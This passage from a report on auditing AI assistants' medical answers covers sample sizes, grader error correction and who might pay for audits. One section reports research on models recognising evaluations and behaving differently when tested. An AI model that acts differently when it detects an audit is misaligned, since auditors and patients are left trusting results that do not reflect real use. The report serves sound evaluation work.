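5. **Continue for several turns.** In some conversations the simulated patient mentions a friend's good result or asks for reassurance. The auditor scores the first reply and the whole conversation separately, since some users stop after one answer.
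6. **Score the answers against fixed criteria.** A single item on balance won't do, because raters passed 96% of the brain and heart aids on one.
7. **Publish the results with the model version and the date, and repeat the audit when the model changes.**

### How many answers are enough?

Suppose the audit looks for mismatched framing, and about 20% of answers have it. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points either way, with 95% confidence, the auditor needs

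n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 1.96² × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05² ≈ 246 answers

where *p* is the expected failure rate and *d* is the margin of error. An auditor with no idea of the rate should assume 50%, which gives 385. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers.

The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but repeated answers about one decision are not. If the model has learned a percentage reduction for one drug and event rates for another, it will probably fail repeatedly on the first drug and pass on the second. The correlation ρ measures this similarity. It is 0 if answers about the same decision are no more alike than other answers, and 1 if they always get the same result. With *m* answers per decision, the auditor needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many answers in total as the formula gives. The table assumes a correlation of 0.2, which is a guess until someone measures it.

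| Decisions | Answers per decision | Total answers | Equivalent independent answers | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | 250 | 43 | 12 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 48 | 11 points |
| 50 | 5 | 250 | 139 | 7 points |
| 89 | 5 | 445 | 247 | 5 points |
| 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 5 points |

If an audit covers only ten decisions, collecting four times as many answers hardly narrows the margin of error. Covering more decisions works much better, and the Ottawa inventory, with about 256 public aids, might supply enough references. Repeating the same questions is still useful if the auditor only wants to know how an assistant handles those ten decisions, or how much its answers vary.

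Comparing two wordings takes more answers than estimating one rate. If mismatched framing rose from 20% to 30% when the user leaned towards surgery, the auditor would need about 290 independent answers to each wording for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Detecting a difference as small as the one in the framing study by Yun and colleagues (76.2% versus 72.0% agreement) would take about 1,700 answers to each wording.

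An audit of this size also can't rule out rare failures. If none of 246 independent answers omitted a dangerous side effect, the true omission rate could still be about 1.2%, or 12,000 in every million answers.

### Programs, experts and trials

Some criteria need no medical judgement, and others can't be settled by reading answers at all.

| Method | What it can check |
|---|---|
| A program | Whether the options on the reference list appear, whether the numbers share a denominator and a time frame, whether links work, which option comes first |
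| Experts | Whether the figures are right, whether the cited source supports them, whether the answer leaves out a serious harm or pads the list with trivial ones, whether the tone favours an option |
| A trial with users | Whether people understand the answer, whether it pushes them towards an option, whether their choices match their values |

A simple program can find "3 in 100" in an answer, but it may not be able to determine whether the figure refers to strokes or bleeds. Experts can, but they are slow, and Durand and colleagues found that some trained raters were harsher than others. If two experts each spent ten minutes per answer on 445 answers, they would need about 148 hours in total and would have to repeat the work for the next model.

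The trial is the slowest of the three. Researchers would randomly assign people facing a real decision to use either the assistant or a good published aid, then measure their knowledge, their values and what they chose. The developer could replace the model before the last participant had decided. It therefore makes more sense to use trials to find out which features of an answer help people, and audits to check whether each new model has those features.

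### Can a model do the grading?

A language model can apply the experts' criteria much faster. The best evidence that this works for medical answers comes from OpenAI's HealthBench, which compared a grading model, GPT-4.1, with doctors on 34 widely used criteria. The model scored 0.71 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and it did better than the average doctor in five of the seven subject areas.

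This is good enough to be useful, but the doctors often disagreed with each other, so a grader can match them and still be wrong about many individual answers. OpenAI was also testing its own model, and the criteria were not about balance. In tests of political balance, the pass rate depended on which model did the grading.

A larger sample doesn't correct a grader's mistakes. Suppose 20% of answers really fail, and the grader catches 90% of those but also fails 10% of the good ones. It will then report a failure rate of

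0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 26%

however many answers it reads. The auditor can correct the figure if experts have graded a random sample of the same answers, which shows how often the grader is wrong in each direction:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarms) / (failures caught − false alarms) = (0.26 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 20%

The auditor has to repeat this check after changing the grader, and probably for each new assistant, since a grader may score some styles of writing more leniently than others. Using graders from more than one company is also safer, because a model may miss a slant it has learned itself.

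### Assistants that recognise a test

An audit is only informative if the assistant treats the auditor like any other user. In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues gave language models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them to identify the tests. Given one of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for humans. Newer models may well be better at this.

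A model can also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's output mentioned being tested in about 13% of the conversations in an automated safety audit. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, it misbehaved somewhat more often. Those safety tests used contrived temptations, and nobody seems to have checked whether models present treatments more evenly when they detect signs of an audit. A medical audit should be harder to spot because its questions are ordinary, but a long series of matched questions from one account would look suspicious.

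An auditor can reduce the problem by spreading the questions over many ordinary accounts and copying the way patients write, including their spelling mistakes. Comparing the results with real conversations that patients agree to share would show whether the assistant does worse outside the audit. The auditor should also keep some questions secret. Otherwise they may end up in the next model's training data, and that model could then do well only on those decisions. The criteria should be public, as they are for decision aids, because it would be good if developers trained their models to meet them.

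### Who has checked assistants so far?

By late 2026, no regulator seems to have published an audit of how evenly general assistants present treatment options. Washington's 2025 list of certified aids contains no AI assistant. The US FDA regulates software as a medical device according to its intended use, so it mostly doesn't review general assistants that their developers don't offer for diagnosis or treatment. An FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI in November 2025, but its subject was mental health devices.

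ECRI, an independent American patient-safety organisation, has come somewhat closer. In January 2026 it named the misuse of AI chatbots as the year's greatest health technology hazard and gave examples of wrong answers, including one about where to place an electrode during surgery that could have burned the patient. These examples show that serious errors happen but not how often, and they concern accuracy more than balance. Most other testing comes from universities, usually with a few dozen questions, or from the developers themselves.

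A permanent auditor would face the National Quality Forum's problem of who should pay. AI developers can afford audits far more easily than the makers of decision aids could afford certification, but an auditor that depends on a handful of companies for money has a reason to be lenient with them. That risk would be smaller if the companies paid into a general fund and had no say in the results, an arrangement the Forum considered for drug and device companies.

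Large buyers of health care could also require an audit. Washington State's rules already let it require or prefer certified aids in its contracts, and its Medicaid programme covers about 2.1 million people. A similar clause could cover any assistant that a hospital offers its patients. Hospitals would be a practical place to start because they can show the auditor the instructions they give the assistant and may be able to keep using one version of the model until the audit is finished.
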